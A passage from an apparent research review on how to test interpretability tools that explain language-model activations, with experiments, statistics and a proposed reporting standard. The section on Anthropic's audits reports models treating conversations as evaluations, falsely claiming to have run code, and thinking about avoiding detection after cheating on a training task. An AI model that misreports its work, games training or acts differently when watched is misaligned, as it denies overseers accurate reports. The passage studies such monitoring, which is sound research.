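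Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a much larger test with a strong text-only baseline. Their system, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and then looks for its cause by editing the prompt. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

With the arguments 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

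Each experiment of this kind yields a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed it by no more than 15. A predictor model reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also call a tool that reads the target's activations up to five times. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

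| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Results were similar with Qwen3-8B as the target. With Opus as the predictor, neither more tool calls nor more positions per call made a difference.

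The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Explanations from the autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. When an explanation did not mention a cause, Opus may have taken that as evidence that there was none.

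Karvonen and colleagues found that the explanations explicitly named the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to Opus's transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001, which suggests that the prediction already captured nearly all of that information from the transcript.

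In one of the failures, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Many of the explanations described listing famous streamers, such as Ninja. That fits "xqc", who is a famous streamer, but it is the wrong cause, and the explanations lowered the predictor's probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

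In another case, the explanations helped. Gemma had misread a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The transcript-only predictor attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. The explanations mentioned the trick at every token and never the surrounding code, which correctly suggested that Gemma had memorized the association.

### Why some tests succeed and others fail

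The positive and null results are compatible because the explanations had to reveal different things. In a model with a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that isn't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this strategy fails for ordinary behaviour, whose cause is usually something in the prompt. The explanation may mention that cause, but it also mentions many other features of the prompt and doesn't indicate which one mattered.

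An activation may also lack the answer, because it reflects what the target computed for one prompt and may not contain what the target would have done with another. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this as one reason for the lack of progress on hints. CHIVE can't show whether this is right, because nobody knows how well a perfect reader of activations would do. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, since using them would come close to running the experiment.

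All three predictors were much more capable than Qwen3-8B, so the null result does not rule out the kind of benefit that Bazzani and Mossing found for a weaker reader. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. After the same training, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. If a model has useful private access to the causes of its behaviour, this training did not bring it out.

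The null result matters for how developers use these tools before releasing a model, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) discuss in a blog post also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Published audits often report what a model "knew" or "viewed" as legitimate. Such statements usually imply that the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else, and the tools did not help to predict causal claims of this kind. Most of these case studies also don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the explanations added. However, the behaviours in CHIVE were mostly simpler, such as coding mistakes, and deliberate deception might leave a clearer trace in the activations.

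Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the main case studies in Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders needed the autoencoders' explanations. They described four behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the paper appeared, and asked for the five likeliest causes. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did so in exactly six for the English prompts that received Russian answers. People who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, whereas the explanations in the Russian case gave Anthropic's researchers a reason to search the training data for that fault.

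## A testing standard for explainer models

No single test answers all four questions about an explainer, and several common tests are misleading on their own. The seven steps below therefore combine several tests. Their order follows the rule that each control should isolate exactly one rival explanation, which Zhang and Xin (2026) applied to their own experiment in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*.

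### 1. State the claim

Researchers should first say which of the four questions they are answering: dependence, specificity, truth or added information. This helps them avoid claiming something they didn't measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists that mistake among four ways interpretability research fails. Its example is treating a classifier's ability to find a concept in a network's activations as evidence that the network computes that concept.

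The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive.

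An auditor who searches explanations for 40 themes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect two false alarms. The paper recommends that researchers state the behaviour, the range of inputs, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. It exempts exploratory work, so an auditor can still browse explanations for ideas, but she should then test each idea on transcripts other than the ones that suggested it.

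### 2. Run the explainer without a vector and with the mean vector

Plausible text may come from the explainer's prior alone. Researchers should run the explainer with its placeholder empty, then with the mean activation of the test collection, to see what the prior produces.

Both runs have a weakness. An empty placeholder is unfamiliar to a trained verbalizer, and the mean activation contains information about the collection. If every text in the collection is a sports report, an explanation of the mean can correctly mention sport, but a specific name or quotation in it is probably invented.

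The next step is to count repeated templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks and listing the sentences and themes that recur. Suppose that 12% of explanations of real activations mention a test, compared with 10% of explanations of the mean activation. Then up to ten in every twelve mentions in the explanations of real activations may not depend on the particular vector being explained.

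A difference between these runs and normal ones shows only that the presence of an ordinary vector matters. Qwen, for example, tended to answer "apple" whatever the injected concept was.

### 3. Swap vectors, add noise and re-inject

Swapping the explainer's input vector for another tests whether its output depends on which vector it receives. The replacement should come from the same layer and have the same topic and last token as the original, because otherwise an explainer that uses only the topic will pass. The likelihood gap, first used on latent codes, measures the effect of the swap without a judge model.

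Zhang and Xin's experiment shows why the choice of replacement matters. They tested whether activations from a small language model, Pythia-160M, could help a larger one, Pythia-410M, when passed to it through a learned linear map. The larger model answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

| Activations in the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own, untouched | 8.8% |
| Its own, re-injected through the same code | 8.8% |
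| Translated from the smaller model and rescaled | 0.8% |
| Translated, but from another question | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |

Re-injection left the score unchanged, so the code that inserts vectors was not causing the damage. Over three runs, the rescaled translations produced about nine correct answers and random vectors none. From that comparison alone, the translations seem to have carried a little information about the questions. But translations from the wrong questions produced about six correct answers, so there is no clear sign that they did. (Zhang and Xin nevertheless read the shuffled result as evidence that the link to the right question mattered.)

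Random vectors mislead because they are unlike anything an explainer received in training. Suppose an explainer wrote the same paragraph for every real activation and nonsense for everything else. Its output would change whenever a random vector replaced the real activation, but never when another real activation did. So an output that stays the same on random vectors, as with the EEG decoders, is strong evidence that the explainer ignores its input, while an output that changes is only weak evidence that it reads the vector.

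Random vectors are more useful as a small disturbance. If a matched replacement has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, the distance between them is about 0.45 times their length. Adding random noise of that size to the original and rescaling gives a similarity of about 0.91. An explainer that reads the relevant fact from the vector should report a different fact after the swap and the same fact after the noise. If the swap and the noise change the reported fact equally often, the explainer is probably just sensitive to any disturbance. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in steering experiments by subtracting the average effect of random vectors of the same length.

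For an explainer, re-injection means replacing each vector with itself, with the same code that performs the swaps. The explanations should then vary only as much as they do between two ordinary runs. More variation points to an error, such as the wrong layer or scale.

Shuffling activations within matched groups only works if each group has at least two members. Zhang and Xin shuffled activations among questions of equal length, but 13 of the 396 questions had no match and kept their own activations. The table gives their stricter version, which leaves those questions out.

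To get a p-value, researchers can shuffle the pairing of explanations and sources B times and count how often a shuffled pairing scores at least as well as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are enough for a result below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. An auditor who tests 40 themes and divides the 5% threshold by 40 needs at least 799 shuffles. Re-pairing existing explanations takes little compute because the explainer does not have to run again.

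The paper also suggests null hypotheses that change the target model: random weights throughout or in one block, a partly trained checkpoint, or a random rotation of all activations at one layer. A rotation preserves the lengths of activations and the angles between them, so a newly trained linear probe could still read them. But the rotated activations would be as unlike a released verbalizer's training data as random vectors are, so the verbalizer would need retraining for a fair test. The paper calls beating such null hypotheses "a low bar".

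### 4. Match explanations to their sources

An explanation may change with the activation vector without giving a reader any specific information. To test for this, a judge model receives one explanation and k texts in random order, and picks the text that the vector came from.

With k = 10 and 200 trials, guessing gives 20 correct matches on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2.

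A score of 28 looks like a 40% improvement on chance, but guessing alone does at least that well about 4% of the time. It is also a tiny effect. If the judge is right with frequency a, and its errors fall evenly on the other texts, its choices carry

log₂ k + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(k − 1)]

bits about which text was the source.

| Correct out of 200 | Probability of doing at least as well by guessing | Information per trial |
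|---|---|---|
| 28 | About 4% | 0.01 bits |
| 40 | Less than 0.01% | 0.06 bits |
| 100 | Negligible | 0.74 bits |
| 200 | Negligible | 3.3 bits |

Forty correct matches almost rule out guessing, but even a perfect score shows only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information per explanation, because the judge only has to tell ten texts apart. An explanation may contain more, but showing this would require a larger k or harder candidates.

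The first round should use easy candidates on ten different topics. An explanation that gives only the topic can score 200 out of 200. The second round should use hard negatives that also end in the same word, and the same explanation should score about 20. If ten such texts are too difficult to write, pairs are acceptable, but chance rises to 100 out of 200 and a perfect score shows only one bit of information per trial.

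Two problems can make a chance result look significant. First, the judge may recognise the original text because the altered ones read less naturally, so researchers should repeat the test with explanations of unrelated activations. If the judge picks the original 15% of the time in that test, the score to beat is 30, and 28 is not a success. Second, the trials may not be independent. If the 200 explanations come from ten positions in each of 20 texts, and all ten positions in a text succeed or fail together, the standard deviation of the score is 13.4 instead of 4.2.

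A score far below chance is also informative. An explainer that guessed would get all 200 trials wrong less than once in a billion attempts, so a score of 0 suggests that the explainer consistently misreports the relevant fact, as the explainer that reverses Alice and Bob does.

### 5. Compare with readers of the text

An explanation may be specific and correct but still only repeat the text. Researchers should therefore give the same questions and text, but not the activations, to three readers: the target model, a copy of the target model trained the same way as the explainer, and the strongest model available to an auditor.

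The strongest reader should also receive the text with an explanation of the original activation, and the text with an explanation of a swapped activation. If it scores 70% from the text alone, 75% with the original activation's explanation and 74% with the swapped one's, only one point of the five-point improvement comes from having the right activation.

Benchmarks of practical usefulness also need this control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an NLA did better than baselines at working out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model. Testing an agent with explanations of unrelated activations would show how much of such an advantage depends on the activations.

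If researchers build a vector themselves, the baseline should receive everything that went into it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested verbalizers on word arithmetic, in which, for example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". At the position of the probed word, which is the best-known position, 80% to 87% of explanations named the target word. But a verbalizer could read "king" and "woman" from the vector and guess "queen".

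The researchers ran two checks that make it unlikely that one input word was enough. Explanations that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often, 91% to 95% of the time. Where the activation for the third word ("woman") never evoked the target by itself, the combined vector still did so in 77% to 82% of explanations. But the verbalizer could still have guessed the target from two words that it read and did not write down. Giving a language model the input words and asking it for the target would test that.

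### 6. Add a positive control

When an explainer fails to report a fact, it may have missed the fact, or the vector may not have contained it. A positive control separates these cases by supplying a fact that the text does not reveal, such as the secret words Torrielli and colleagues used. Researchers should train a probe on activations from the same layer and positions to confirm that the fact is there. The probe should also do much worse on arbitrary labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. If the probe detects a fact that the explainer does not report, the explainer has missed it, but if neither detects it, the explainer's failure is hard to interpret.

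The control also shows how strongly an explainer's failure to name a secret word counts as evidence that the model doesn't have it. Suppose the explainer names the word at 20% of positions when the model has the secret, and never otherwise. Not naming the word at one position lowers the odds that the model has the secret by only a fifth, but not naming it at any of 20 independent positions lowers them by a factor of about 87. Neighbouring positions are rarely independent, so the real factor is smaller.

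Secret words are an easy control, so passing a test that uses them can give false confidence. Injected concepts allow a finer test because researchers can lower the injection strength until the explainer stops mentioning the concept, then report that strength.

### 7. Audit individual claims

An explanation can pass all the earlier steps because of one good claim. Researchers should therefore draw claims at random from many explanations and check each against the text. If the explainer has a reconstructor, they should also flip each claim and measure the effect with an independent reconstructor. The share of grounded claims is hard to interpret unless researchers know how sensitive the test is, so the flips need a positive control too.

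Testing a claim about what a state does requires an intervention, usually steering with an edited explanation. Gao and colleagues show how this can mislead when the behaviour is a multiple-choice answer. They computed steering vectors from questions about social situations in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". The vectors were meant to push models towards one of these meanings and away from another.

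The researchers then reassigned the letters, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", and used the same vectors. The models' preference (a difference in log-likelihood) moved 3.00 towards the old letter and 0.33 away from the intended meaning. Under the original letters, the two effects were equal by definition (both 4.63), so the test could not distinguish them. On another dataset, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. A steering test of an explanation should therefore repeat the question with the options relabelled, or let the model answer freely.

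### What each pattern of results permits

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Explanations are much the same with real vectors, the mean vector and none | The output comes from the prior. |
| Random vectors change the explanations, but swaps do not | The explainer reacts to unfamiliar input. Nothing shows that it reads real activations. |
| Swaps between topics change them, but swaps within matched groups do not | The explainer reads the topic or something equally coarse. Its details deserve no trust. |
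| Swaps within matched groups change them more than noise does, but matching with hard negatives is at chance | The explainer responds to specific differences, but its words do not convey them to an ordinary reader. |
| Matching succeeds with hard negatives, but the strongest text-only reader does as well | The explanations are specific and correct on the tested facts. They add nothing for an auditor who has the text and that reader. |
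| The right explanation helps the strongest text-only reader, and a swapped one does not | The explanations add something to the text, at least for that reader and task. |
| Reconstruction is good, but most checked claims are false | The explanations identify activations without describing them correctly. |
| The explainer finds nothing and fails the positive control | The audit is uninformative. |
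| The explainer finds nothing and passes the positive control | Content as strong and as widespread as the control is probably absent. |
| A claim is true, but the relevant intervention leaves behaviour unchanged | The model may represent the fact. There is no evidence that the fact caused the behaviour. |

The row on reconstruction follows the argument of Šekrst and Geld.

### How Anthropic reports explanations in its audits

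Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) devotes a section to NLA explanations. A Claude-based investigator with access to an NLA read transcripts and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. Most transcripts came from an early snapshot, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

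The card words its examples with some care, but its list of patterns is blunter, with entries such as "The model thinks the environment is fake". In one example, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. The explanations "suggested" that the model viewed the conversation as a graded exercise, and one described "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In another example, the model wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively" about a game strategy, though it had no tool for running code. Explanations at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

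The section describes no runs with swapped activations and no investigator working without the NLA. Both controls would matter here because a good reader might have reached the same conclusions from the text alone. The long conversation really was synthetic, and the coding transcript shows that the model could not have run anything. A matched control for the coding case would be the same sentence in a session where the model had run the simulation.

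Anthropic concludes that the patterns resemble those in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. This is reassuring only to the extent that the method would have detected a worse problem if there were one. A positive control would help show whether the method can detect such problems.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports such findings as a percentage. The blogger cheema (2026) quotes its scoring rule in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect a state to a concrete choice by the model. For evaluation awareness, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

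cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The scoring rule makes the problem worse, because it requires that the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". That is a causal claim, and a judge cannot establish it by reading explanations next to a transcript. Karvonen and colleagues' tests with edited prompts found that such explanations did not help strong models predict causes. The share of transcripts that reach 6 when the explanations come from other transcripts would show how much of the 43% depends on the right activations.

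Wording also varies between announcements and papers. When Anthropic announced NLAs in May, it wrote that they "revealed" that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection after cheating on a training task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more cautious in the accompanying paper. They state that training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they check their case studies with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

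### What every report should publish

Published work already recommends or uses the following:

- The claim, its scope, the uncertainty of the result and the null hypotheses tested, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.
- Results without activations, which Jakkli and colleagues recommend for activation oracles, and results from the text alone, following Li and colleagues.
- Separate scores for usefulness, support in the text and quality of writing, as Lek and colleagues report them.
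- Rival methods run under the same conditions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) retrained three earlier verbalizers on its own data and allowed Patchscopes a single insertion point. This removes the advantage of many attempts, though it also gave LatentQA one activation instead of the whole stretch of text that the method was designed for.
- Independent evidence for any finding about a model's motives, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies.

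Other items are proposals made here, although most adapt existing tests:

- How often each recurring theme appears with the mean vector and with no vector.
- The rule for forming matched groups, the number of vectors without a partner, and the effect of noise as large as the swap.
- Matching scores for easy and hard candidates, with k, the number of independent texts, and the score from unrelated explanations.
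- The detection rate per position on a positive control, next to the accuracy of a probe on the same activations.
- A random sample of complete explanations, including those from the control runs, alongside any examples that the researchers chose.
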